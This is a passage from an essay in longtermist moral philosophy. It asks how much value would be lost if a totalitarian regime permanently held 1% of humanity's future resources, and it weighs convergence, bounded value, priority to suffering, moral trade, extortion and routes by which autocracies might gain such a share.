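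But the argument applies equally to anything else that people never tire of. MacAskill and Assadi mention the wish to live as long as possible and the wish to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Competition can have a similar effect. One person who wants to be the richest alive is satisfied once they are, but many people competing to be the richest can use up resources without limit. Even people who spend their surplus on morality may be wrong about what is moral, and fill space with temples to their god. If the argument is right, nearly all of the seized 1% in a totalitarian regime would go to whatever the ruler wants without limit, whether or not that is good.

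A forum user posting as simon 1 defends a narrower kind of convergence, among people who want to do whatever is right rather than some particular thing they take to be right. These people will be unsure what is right, and by pooling their information they should come to similar views. Here simon 1 appeals to agreement theorems, which show that ideally rational people with the same starting assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing. But simon 1 acknowledges that no amount of information will settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows.

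This argument is more plausible for open societies than for the regime in the example. A totalitarian government probably has a fixed ideology and strong reasons to control the information its subjects pool. Societies could also converge on a mistake, in which case surviving futures would resemble one another but not the best possible future.

Partial convergence makes the 1% example stronger. If everyone except the regime eventually uses resources in the best way, a certain and permanent seizure removes the full 1% of an ideal future, because the seized resources would otherwise have had the best possible use. The loss is smaller if hardly anyone converges, because other people would have wasted most of those resources too. It is close to zero if everyone converges, including the regime. Convergence is therefore a reason to dismiss the regime only if its rulers will converge too.

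### Dividing resources among many groups

MacAskill and Assadi's first general argument against Dichotomy applies even if any single group's use of resources is all-or-nothing. Different groups might divide up space and keep their own values. If some groups use their territory in the best way and the rest produce almost nothing, the total value depends on how much territory the first groups hold, and could be 3%, 40% or 99% of the best possible. Individuals may also split their own budgets between their self-interest, what is really morally valuable and what they mistakenly believe is, which creates further intermediate outcomes.

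People can also influence these shares. Giving groups with better values slightly more power when settlement begins would slightly increase the expected value of the future, without drastically changing humanity's prospects. A 1% seizure would slightly decrease it in the same way. The only assumption about value this requires is that a territory's contribution doesn't depend much on what happens elsewhere.

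Even some pessimists about the future should accept that possible futures vary by degrees. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the best use of resources is very likely far better than most other likely uses, and expects the future to have almost no value unless humanity adopts a comprehensive process of reflection to decide how to use its resources. But the commenter expects that such a process might govern only some percentage of resources, and that about the same percentage of possible value would be achieved. On this view, a regime that seizes 1% of resources does serious damage only if it takes resources that the process would have governed. If the process would have governed 10% of all resources and the regime seizes a representative 1%, the loss is about 0.1% of the value of an ideal future.

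In simon 1's view, division could support Dichotomy instead. If space has a vast number of owners, the good and bad territories average out, so nearly every surviving future has about the same value. That value would be hard to influence, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. But simon 1 agrees that with only a few groups, Dichotomy is less plausible and promoting better uses of resources might matter more than reducing existential risk.

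If territories are the same size and each independently has a 50% chance of being used perfectly and a 50% chance of being wasted, the expected total value is 0.5 of the maximum. With ten territories, the total typically differs from this by about 0.16 (one standard deviation), and with a million, by only 0.0005. With a million territories, surviving futures would therefore be nearly identical in value, as simon 1 expects.

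But a regime that seizes 1% of resources holds as much as 10,000 of the million small territories, and it replaces their independent decisions with those of a single government. If that government wastes everything it holds, the expected total drops from 0.5 to 0.495, which is ten times the typical chance variation. The result also requires the territories to be independent. If they inherit their values or laws from a common source, whatever shaped that source could make them all better or worse at once, and averaging would not remove the effect. Division among very many groups does make a change confined to one typical territory negligible, but not the seizure of 1% of all resources.

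### Averaging over rival theories

Nobody knows whether civilisations converge, how many groups will share space, or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories, one on which the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and another on which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They should then think there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas Dichotomy implies that there is almost no chance of this.

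MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is "too quick", because the two theories may differ on how much is at stake. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 on the two-group theory but only 1 on the other theory. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, every future the other theory allows is close to zero. The combined distribution then has 75% of its probability near zero and 25% near the top, so futures again fall into two groups. If a 1% seizure makes no difference on the two-group theory, the expected loss from it is at most half of 0.01, or 0.005. The expected loss from an extra percentage point of catastrophe risk is about 5, a thousand times as much.

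Whether the stakes differ like this depends on how one compares value across moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. One option is to assume that the difference in value between a worthless outcome and the best possible one is the same on every theory. Then neither theory has higher stakes, and the middle of the distribution keeps its probability. Another is to assume that some everyday difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today, matters equally on every theory. This gives more weight to theories on which the best uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary ones, which are the theories that favour Dichotomy.

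MacAskill and Assadi answer that this second method gives too much weight to theories with extreme stakes. If a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better than most others outweighs a more moderate one, then a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better outweighs both, unless it is at least a hundred times less probable. MacAskill and Assadi don't think anyone knows enough to be confident that it is that improbable. The same reasoning applies to theories on which the best uses are ten billion times better, or more, so the expected value of the best use would have no finite limit. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the method, but it doesn't show which method to use instead.

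MacAskill and Assadi also consider an argument that links convergence to the stakes: morality matters more if there are objective moral truths, and civilisations would find and follow those truths if there were any. They reply that people can know a moral truth and ignore it. simon 1 doubts the first claim, because someone who thinks that moral judgements express attitudes can still hold that helping the poor is just as important without objective moral facts.

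The averaging argument is also limited because being unsure how good the future will be is different from being able to change it. Suppose the owners of a million territories will produce a fixed average value that nobody can influence, and nobody knows whether it is 0.2 or 0.8. The possible values would be spread out, but reducing the risk of extinction would still be the only way to help. To refute Maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi also need cases in which someone can change the result by degrees, such as a 1% seizure that people could prevent.

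For that example, it is simpler to average the loss directly than to look at the shape of the distribution. Someone who is 90% sure that losing 1% of resources makes no difference in the end, and who thinks the stakes are the same either way, should still count a tenth of the loss. In the most favourable case, where a certain and permanent seizure would otherwise lose 1% of the value of an ideal future, the expected loss is 0.1%, which only just meets the threshold for a grand challenge. Less favourable assumptions put it below the threshold. Strong but imperfect confidence in Dichotomy therefore stops many versions of the example from being grand challenges, although it doesn't reduce the expected loss to zero.

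### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Some critics of the 2026 paper don't accept that Maxipok needs anything as strong as Dichotomy. Cotton-Barratt argues in his collected forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that calling Maxipok false is a category mistake, because a heuristic can be more or less useful but not true or false. "Strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone pursuing the impartial good should adopt Maxipok as a guiding principle, could be false. He rejects that claim because other heuristics may work better, and he did so even when he roughly accepted Dichotomy.

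Both readings have support in Bostrom's work. "A rule of thumb" suggests a heuristic, while "priority number one, two, three and four" sounds much more like strong maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi's precise version is closer to the strong reading, since it concerns all of the highest-stakes decisions. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have endorsed that version even when he generally believed in Maxipok. He also points out that one can refute it by showing that better actions exist, without telling anyone how to find them. He would want practical guidance, and an argument that following the guidance would do more good than following Maxipok, before giving up a useful rule.

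This limits what anyone can conclude from the 1% regime. The example describes a loss that a strict follower of Maxipok would ignore, but not how to recognise a technology that would cause one, or how much time to spend looking for it. If these technologies are rare or hard to identify, ignoring them could still be a sensible policy. If people can spot them in advance, Maxipok would need only a modest change, with its followers still reducing existential risk but also watching for events that permanently redistribute resources.

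Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, which he finds much more plausible. It concerns lock-in, which happens when a civilisation, or part of one, enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. He suggests that most lock-ins with predictable and harmful long-term effects leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so someone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He emphasises "most", and accepts that a future split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't would be an exception.

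A 1% seizure would be another, much smaller exception. Suppose there are ten equally likely harmful lock-ins, of which nine destroy 95% of the future's value and the tenth divides the future in half and wastes one half. The tenth accounts for about 5.5% of the total expected loss. If it is a 1% seizure instead, it accounts for about 0.1%. Small seizures would have to be far more likely than total ones, or far easier to prevent, to deserve comparable attention. Cotton-Barratt offers his claim as an intuition, and nobody has counted the possible lock-ins. But if he is even roughly right, a 1% seizure is a poor example of the non-drastic losses that should worry people, and larger divisions of resources make a better case against Maxipok.

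Maxipok may also have a political advantage. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on locking in particular values, or even a particular way of making decisions. Stopping a 1% seizure could be especially hard to negotiate, because governments would have to agree on which regime should not get the share, and that regime might be taking part in the talks.

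## What a share of resources is worth, and what the regime would do with it

The loss formula assumes that value is proportional to resources, so whoever takes 1% of the resources also takes about 1% of the value. On this kind of view, called linear, a region of space adds the same amount of value whether the rest of the universe is full or empty, and two equally well-used galaxies are worth twice as much as one. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing.

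*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in *Better Futures*, estimates that humanity could ever affect 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Losing one per cent of the total would mean losing 200 million galaxies, and on the same view, success elsewhere would not reduce that loss.

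### If value has an upper limit

Many people find this hard to believe, because a much smaller future already seems close to ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, with almost no suffering, war or environmental damage. Few people would trade a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On a linear view they should, if the better future is more than a thousand times larger and just as good per person.

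One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi write the value of an outcome as

V = f(sum of wellbeing),

where the sum covers everyone who ever lives, and f always rises but never passes some maximum. They don't choose a particular function, but a simple one shows the effect. Let V = 1 − e^(−x), where x is total wellbeing in some convenient unit and 1 is the limit. Suppose also that an ideal civilisation would come so close to the limit that its value is 1 for practical purposes. A regime then takes 1% of resources from people who would have used them as well as everyone else does, and produces nothing with them.

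| x before the seizure | Value before | Value after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0952 | 0.0943 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.628 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.999950 | 0.0005% |

In the top row, the civilisation is far from the limit and the curve is nearly straight, so the regime destroys almost 1% of the small amount of value there is. In the bottom row, the civilisation has nearly reached the limit, and the loss is about 200 times too small to make the seizure a grand challenge. With this function, the loss from wasting 1% of resources falls below the threshold once the civilisation has achieved about 97% of the possible value.

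The same reasoning applies to much larger seizures. If x is 1,000, a regime could waste 99% of all resources and still leave the others with an x of 10, which is enough to come within a hundredth of a per cent of the limit. So anyone who dismisses the 1% regime because a small part of the universe is enough for a near-perfect future must also dismiss a regime that wastes nearly everything, as long as the others are happy and left alone. Most people who worry about existential catastrophe would not want to accept that conclusion.

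Bounded views also make present choices depend on facts that seem irrelevant to them. On these views, the value of an extra happy life depends on how much wellbeing already exists, so someone deciding whether to resist the regime would need to know how well people lived in ancient societies and whether there are flourishing aliens in galaxies nobody will ever see.

If there are many aliens, the limit may make no practical difference. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and humanity's whole future would be a very short stretch of the universe's total. Suppose aliens have already brought x to 5 and humanity will add 0.001. Taking away 1% of humanity's contribution removes 0.9995% of the value that humanity adds. The scale for grand challenges runs from human extinction to an ideal human future, so the seizure counts for almost exactly as much on that scale as on a linear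 view.

A defender could instead apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes, and ignore the aliens. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this can lead people to prefer one option even though the other is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value, and more likely for some levels. The limit also has to fall in a convenient range, low enough that many possible futures come close to it but high enough that the present world does not. If the present world were already close to the limit, there would be little reason to care about the long-term future.

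People who are unsure whether value has a limit need a way to weigh the possibilities. Suppose someone finds the linear view and a low-limit view equally likely, and sets the value of the best feasible future at 1 on both. If other people would have used the seized resources perfectly, the loss is 1% on the linear view and close to zero on the low-limit view, so the average is about 0.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this method gives the linear view too little weight. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the linear view's influence on choices of a familiar size by a factor of a billion, despite having learned nothing about ethics. On the methods MacAskill and Moorhouse find more plausible, the linear view gets more than half the weight, so the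 average loss is above 0.5%.

### Whether badness has a limit too

If the regime produces suffering, rather than nothing as assumed so far, a limit on how good the future can be is much less reassuring, because it is hard to believe in a matching limit on how bad things can get. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can accept this future or gamble on a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of a painless end is over 90%. That threshold seems about right, whereas a utopia ten times the size doesn't seem nearly ten times as good.

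The loss from a cruel regime then depends on whether good and bad are combined before or after the limit is applied. One method subtracts all the bad from all the good and applies f to the result. The other applies a function to the good and the bad separately and then combines them. Suppose a civilisation has an x of 10, and a regime turns 1% of its resources from happiness to equally intense suffering. That leaves 9.9 units of good and 0.1 units of bad. Subtracting first gives 9.8, and the future loses 0.001% of the possible value. Applying the function separately gives about 0.99995 for the good and 0.095 for the bad, so the loss is about 9.5%, nearly ten thousand times as large.

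MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate accounting more natural. Subtracting the bad from the good first has a strange result. A million galaxies of misery, balanced by just enough happy galaxies, would be no better than extinction, but adding a common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole a mostly great future. Separate accounting has an extreme result too. If a utopia around one star is worth half the maximum, and suffering counts equally, then one bad star system among 10²² is enough to rule out a mostly great future, and a regime with 1% of resources would hold 10²⁰ of them.

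So upper limits on value are a good reason to ignore a regime that wastes its share of resources, but not to ignore one that uses its share to torture people.

### How much better the best uses are

Even if value has no limit, 1% of resources need not produce 1% of the value, because people may use different resources very differently. MacAskill and Assadi discuss a claim they call *Extremity of the Best*, that the best use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. They count it as true, roughly, if the likely uses that have positive value but aren't close to the best are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the near-best uses.

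The claim depends on how the best use of resources compares with the things people are likely to do with them. It would be a mistake to argue for it on the grounds that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, and the best one therefore vastly better than almost all the others. People don't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of metal and rubber is one.

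The better evidence comes from extreme experiences, and it bears on the claim most directly if pleasure and pain are all that matter. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, or perhaps all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect both men were exaggerating, but they also point out that the two had very similar brains, and minds built differently might be capable of much more intense experiences.

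In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy tried to measure such differences. They propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and are common enough to matter for policy. The rival hypothesis is that they are at most ten times as intense, as a happiness scale from 0 to 10 seems to imply. In a pilot survey, 97 adults compared their most intense experiences with their second most intense. Over half said the top one was at least twice as intense, and more than 85% described a bigger gap than their own scores on a 0–10 scale implied. In simulations, a distribution with many extreme values fitted the answers better than a narrow one.

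This is weak support for *Extremity of the Best*. The sample was small, and the respondents had to put numbers on memories. Even if Gómez-Emilsson and Percy are right, their hundredfold range runs from the mildest experiences to the strongest, while MacAskill and Assadi's test requires the best uses of resources to be a thousand times as good as the average of the other good ones. Most of the difference would have to come from future minds.

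Research on perception gives some reason to expect smaller differences. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the felt strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Each tenfold increase in the brightness of a light adds about the same amount to how bright it looks, so a thousandfold increase adds only three steps. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly. But the law might hold within each kind of experience and not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby may be many times better than eating ice cream.

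People's choices between gambles are also evidence against the claim. MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between a guarantee of ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than the best familiar ones, the gamble would be the better choice. Most people would probably take the guarantee, or at least hesitate. But they may be unable to imagine what they are turning down, and evolution did not select for the greatest joy that a mind can feel.

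MacAskill and Assadi conclude that nobody should be confident either way, especially since it is even less clear how to test the claim if knowledge, beauty or satisfied preferences matter as well as pleasure. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse are more confident of a weaker claim. They think it very plausible that only a small fraction of likely uses achieve more than half the value of the best. On a linear view, this would make the future disappointing, but it doesn't imply that ordinary uses are worthless compared with the best.

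### Whose share the regime takes

If the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, the loss depends much more on whose resources the regime takes than on how many. Suppose 10% of resources belong to people who will put them to the best use, while everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per unit. The future is then worth 0.1009 on a scale where 1 is ideal. If a wasteful regime takes its 1% entirely from the first group, it destroys 0.01, which is ten times the threshold and about a tenth of the future's value. If it takes its 1% from everyone else, it destroys 0.00001, a hundredth of the threshold.

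A seizure may fall more heavily on the people who would have used their resources best. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if space goes to whoever arrives first, it will end up with those most willing and able to grab it, and they see no reason why people with better values would be more likely to win a contest of force. People with scruples may well be worse at it. But the best users might be scattered across many territories or live far from the regime, in which case it would take no larger a share of their resources than of anyone else's.

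This also affects what people should protect. Someone who accepts *Extremity of the Best* has little reason to stop the regime from taking territory that its owners would have covered in casinos, unless the regime would use it to do harm. But they should care a great deal about who holds the few territories where people are seriously trying to do the most good. Someone who thinks that most decent societies use resources about equally well should care instead about how much territory the regime takes, because losing 1% of resources would mean losing roughly 1% of the value, whichever territory it came from.

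### What the regime does with its share

The value that each unit of resources produces under the regime, r, could be anywhere from well above zero to far below it. It depends at least as much on the regime's goals as on how it rules, and the word "totalitarian" describes only how it rules.

A regime might waste its share. It could fill its territory with monuments and weapons, or hold millions of star systems in reserve and never use them. North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, probably spends around a quarter of its national income on its armed forces and nuclear programme. A government that applied similar priorities to 200 million galaxies would have an r close to zero, and the loss would be whatever other people would have achieved there.

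The regime might also give its subjects lives worth living. A government with unlimited energy and advanced medicine would have no need to keep people hungry, and it might prefer them contented. If wellbeing is all that matters and other people would have left the territory empty, the seizure could make the future better. If they would have filled it with slightly happier people, the loss is only that small difference in wellbeing. Anyone who also accepts *Extremity of the Best* would find this difference trivial, because free and unfree lives of a familiar kind would both have far less value than the best use of the same resources.

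Many people will think this leaves out what is wrong with totalitarian government, but they can include it by giving freedom a value of its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a society may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the total very low. A society that scores 0.9 on each of five factors is worth 0.59. If a regime cuts autonomy to 0.1 and leaves the other four unchanged, the value drops to 0.066. On this view, a regime whose subjects are content but can't choose anything important destroys nearly as much value as one that leaves its territory empty.

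The historical record suggests worse possibilities. The Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prison at Tuol Sleng combined mass killing or forced labour with systematic torture. By one count, which leaves out accidental famines, totalitarian regimes have caused about 60% of all deaths from mass violence since 1800, and democracies less than 3%. Death tolls miss much of the harm. North Korea has killed far fewer people in recent decades than Stalin or Mao did, but nearly half of its population is malnourished and it holds political prisoners in labour camps. South Korea, which was part of the same country until the 1940s, is more than 20 times richer per person.

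It's unclear how much of this would apply to a regime that controlled galaxies. Some of the worst suffering in the twentieth century came from failed policies, such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Regimes also used terror to control people, but better surveillance might make terror unnecessary. A technologically advanced regime would rarely cause suffering by accident, so the amount of suffering would depend mainly on whether its rulers wanted people to suffer.

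Some rulers have wanted exactly that. Recent work on ideological fanaticism concentrates on people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy they see as wholly evil, and a readiness to use any means. Such people often think their enemies deserve to suffer, and wealth and security don't remove that motive. The same researchers asked adults in six countries whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed and also said, in answer to other questions, that such punishment should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%.

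These numbers are alarming, but they are poor evidence of what a government would do. The respondents were paid to take an online survey, which gave them a reason to click through it quickly. The question was abstract, and many gave inconsistent answers. Even people who sincerely agree with a statement about hell may be unwilling to create a hell themselves. The survey shows that the wish for endless punishment isn't confined to a few sadists, so a regime with the means to inflict it might find supporters.

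Even a vindictive regime would probably use most of its resources for something other than causing suffering. If it used 1% of its share to cause the worst possible suffering and wasted the rest, and if that suffering were as bad per unit of resources as the best use is good, r would be −0.01. When u is 0.1, the loss would be only a tenth larger than under a regime that wasted everything. For r to be −0.9, as in the worst case in the earlier table, a regime would have to make causing suffering its main activity, or suffering would have to count for much more than happiness.

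### Views that give priority to preventing suffering

Many people think that suffering counts for more than happiness. Some hold that no amount of pleasure for one person can make up for the torture of another, and others that a unit of intense pain outweighs a unit of intense joy. In humans, terrible pain is also much easier to cause than rapturous joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* attributes this to evolution, since an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes but can't gain anything comparable as quickly. The regime could therefore produce a great deal of misery with few resources if its subjects had minds like ours.

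A calculation that MacAskill and Moorhouse made for a different purpose fits the 1% regime exactly. If 1% of all resources go to the worst possible use and the rest to the best, and good and bad count equally, the future is two percentage points worse than if all resources went to the best use. If bad counts a hundred times as much as good, the future is worse than extinction. The next table extends the calculation to other weights, and to a future in which people outside the regime achieve only a tenth of what is possible.

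| Weight on suffering | Total value if the other 99% is ideal | Total value if the other 99% achieves a tenth of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.89 | −0.001 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.901 |

In a note to *Better Futures*, MacAskill says that after allowing for moral uncertainty he would give suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. He also thinks the future will probably achieve less than a tenth of the value it could. With a weight of ten, a regime that put its 1% of resources to the worst possible use would cancel all the good in the other 99%. With a weight of four, it would cancel about 40%. On these assumptions, which are moderate by the standards of people who give priority to suffering, a seemingly marginal loss would be something like an existential catastrophe.

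They do require the worst possible use, which is unlikely, but an unlikely outcome can still account for most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the regime has an r of −0.9 before suffering is given any extra weight, and a 95% chance that it wastes its share, giving an r of 0. If suffering and happiness count equally, the average r is −0.045, and the expected loss from a certain and permanent seizure is about 0.15%. If suffering counts ten times as much, the average r is −0.45 and the expected loss is 0.55%, more than four-fifths of which comes from the 5% chance. With that weighting, making a 1% regime less cruel might be the most valuable thing anyone could do about it, even if they could do nothing to make it smaller.

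The strictest view of this kind, negative utilitarianism, gives no weight to happiness. It doesn't fit the definition of a grand challenge, which measures everything against the gap in value between painless extinction and an ideal civilisation. If only suffering matters, and we set aside animals and aliens, that gap is zero, because neither outcome contains any suffering. A negative utilitarian would still care about the regime, but couldn't express how much as a percentage of an ideal future. They might also prefer extinction to any future that risked such a regime, which many people regard as a reason to reject the view.

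MacAskill suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing vast suffering. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create terrible things, and he thinks it is hard to find ways to reduce the worst risks, though he says he is far from certain. The first reason is weaker here than in general, because the example already assumes that a totalitarian government holds 1% of everything.

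Another reply is that there is a natural limit to how bad the regime could be for its subjects. If people could end their lives when life became unbearable, most of those who went on living would find life worth continuing, and r would not fall far below zero. A regime that needed willing workers would then have some reason to treat them tolerably.

But people often endure terrible lives out of fear, hope, religious belief or concern for their families, so their survival doesn't prove that life is good for them. And a regime that wants people to suffer would stop them from killing themselves. Prisons routinely do this, and North Korea and wartime Germany stopped people from leaving the country. If the subjects were digital minds, the regime could restore them from copies, or build them without the ability to choose death. The reply has some force when suffering comes from neglect, but very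 little when the regime intends it.

### Whether the other 99% could buy better treatment

The people who control the other 99% of resources would be much richer than the regime. Many of them would presumably want its subjects to have better lives, and they might be able to pay the regime to allow it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse that follows *No Easy Eutopia*, calls such exchanges moral trade. For example, someone who cares about a forest can buy the land to save it from loggers, which leaves both sides better off by their own standards.

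The gains from trade are largest when the two sides want different things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a small group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get the other galaxies, each side gets nearly everything it wants. Similarly, a regime that cared mainly about territory or prestige might give up its cruelty in return for modest concessions.

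Suppose the regime has an r of −0.9 and would treat its subjects neutrally, raising r to zero, in return for another 0.1% of all resources. If the people giving up those resources would have used them with a u of 0.1, they lose 0.0001 of an ideal future and gain 0.009, which is 90 times as much. Forethought suggests that even if most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital beings, a minority could trade resources to improve it, as long as the improvement didn't require many. Superintelligent AI might also help by making contracts that neither side could break and by finding deals that people would have missed.

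The regime has to be willing to trade, though. Trade works badly between groups that each want as many resources as possible for completely different uses, because resources that satisfy one group are useless to the other. It also works badly when groups care about the same thing but disagree about it. Two groups who each want the whole universe to worship their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, rulers who think that punishing heretics is a sacred duty may regard any payment to stop as a bribe. People who see compromise as betrayal are also the most likely to run the cruellest regimes, so trade is most likely to improve the regimes that were least cruel to begin with.

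If the regime knows that outsiders will hand over galaxies to prevent torture, it also has a reason to threaten to torture people whom it would otherwise have left alone. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Alice has no interest in hurting animals for its own sake, but she threatens to mistreat them to extort resources from Bob, who cares about them. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

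The 99% could refuse to pay the regime for anything, which would make threats pointless if the regime believed they would hold to it. But then they couldn't pay to help the subjects of a regime that was cruel for its own reasons, and it may be impossible to tell from outside whether a regime is cruel for its own reasons or to extract payment. Laws against extortion might help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with very different values could agree on which hard bargains count as threats. The regime's threats may also be more credible than its promises. Hitler, for example, invaded the Soviet Union less than two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it.

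MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into the problem and that little has been written publicly about it, partly because discussing threats might encourage them. So it is unclear whether bargaining would raise or lower the expected value of r. If threats are common, the loss formula is also incomplete, because it assumes that the rest of civilisation carries on as before. Suppose the regime wastes everything it holds, never hurts anyone, and extorts 2% of what the others have. The ransom then destroys about twice as much value as the original seizure did.

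## How a new technology could give a regime a lasting share

MacAskill and Moorhouse's example doesn't specify which technology would give a regime a lasting share of resources, which it could then waste or use to extort more. But elsewhere in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they discuss several developments that could concentrate power, and related work suggests four main routes. An existing autocracy could survive until people divide up space. A small group could use AI to take over a state. A country could outgrow its rivals. A state or company could claim resources in space before anyone else does.

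It is harder to explain why any of these would leave a regime with a share of about 1%. A regime strong enough to seize part of space against its rivals' will might be strong enough to seize nearly all of it, and a weak one might get nothing.

The timing of all four routes depends on AI that can replace human researchers and, by controlling robots, factory workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such AI would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. An "industrial explosion" could follow, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, and output doubles every few years or every few months. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, people may have to decide who owns what in space while some of today's governments are still in power.

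### Why a small share of space is enough

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if people captured 0.1% of the Sun's output and turned it into useful work at 10% efficiency, they would have over a billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. A regime with 1% of the Sun's output would have ten times that. It would be a minor power in the solar system, but far richer than all of present civilisation.

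It would also have enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. The probes would need to carry only information and enough machinery to start building when they arrive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the minimum energy for accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light at less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is about one probe for every galaxy that humanity could reach. A regime with 1% of the Sun's output could collect that much energy in under two hours.

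So energy alone wouldn't limit a small power to a small share of space. If each galaxy belonged to whoever arrived first, launching early would matter more than having a large economy, because a later probe can't overtake one already travelling at nearly the speed of light. This is a reason to doubt that groups would get space in proportion to their power, unless they agreed to divide it that way or the stronger ones stopped the weaker ones from launching.

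### An autocracy that survives until the division

A regime could gain a lasting share of resources without conquering other countries. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario called "One country is lost", in which a totalitarian government in a large country uses AI and surveillance to entrench itself. The government wouldn't have to invent the technology, because it could buy, copy or steal it. 80,000 Hours thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future, since such a government could also influence how people govern space.

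The regime has to survive until the division and still be strong enough that others will bargain with it. War, revolt or a failed succession could remove it first, as they have removed many earlier regimes. Other countries could also refuse to recognise its claims, but if it had nuclear weapons they might prefer to let it have a share.

Many people already live under governments that might follow this route. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026) counts 35 closed autocracies, countries whose citizens can't elect their leaders or legislature, up from 22 in 2019. These 35 countries have 2.3 billion people, or 28% of the world's population, more than in all democracies combined. Another 46% live in electoral autocracies, whose elections aren't free or fair enough to count as democratic.

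Their economic weight is harder to establish. China, which Nord and colleagues class as a closed autocracy, accounts for 19.6% of world output in 2025, adjusted for price differences, according to Statistics Times' *Countries by projected GDP* (2025), which uses International Monetary Fund data. Closed autocracies together must therefore produce more than that. The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026) puts all autocracies' share of world output at nearly half in 2022, double their share in the 1990s.

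These figures measure the power of autocrats in general, and far fewer people live under totalitarian rule in the strict sense. Many closed autocracies leave their subjects alone in large parts of life. Haiti is on the list because it has no elected government, not because its government controls everything.

An autocracy's share also depends on the rule for dividing resources. The next table applies three simple rules to China and North Korea, using Nord and colleagues' count of 179 countries in the world.

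| Rule | China | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output | about 20% | under 0.1% |
| In proportion to population | about 17% | about 0.3% |
| The same for every country | about 0.6% | about 0.6% |

None of the rules gives either country 1%. North Korea, the clearest current example of a totalitarian government, gets its largest share under the rule that doesn't factor in its poverty. A regime would need a middle-sized economy, a large one that had fallen behind, or a small one that had grown unusually fast to receive 1% in proportion to its output.

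MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some autocracies might grow fast because they may be able to make their people save more, so that more output goes into building factories, and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. Small differences in growth rate add up quickly when growth is explosive. If a country with 0.1% of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world took eighteen months to double, its share would rise to about 1% after ten years.

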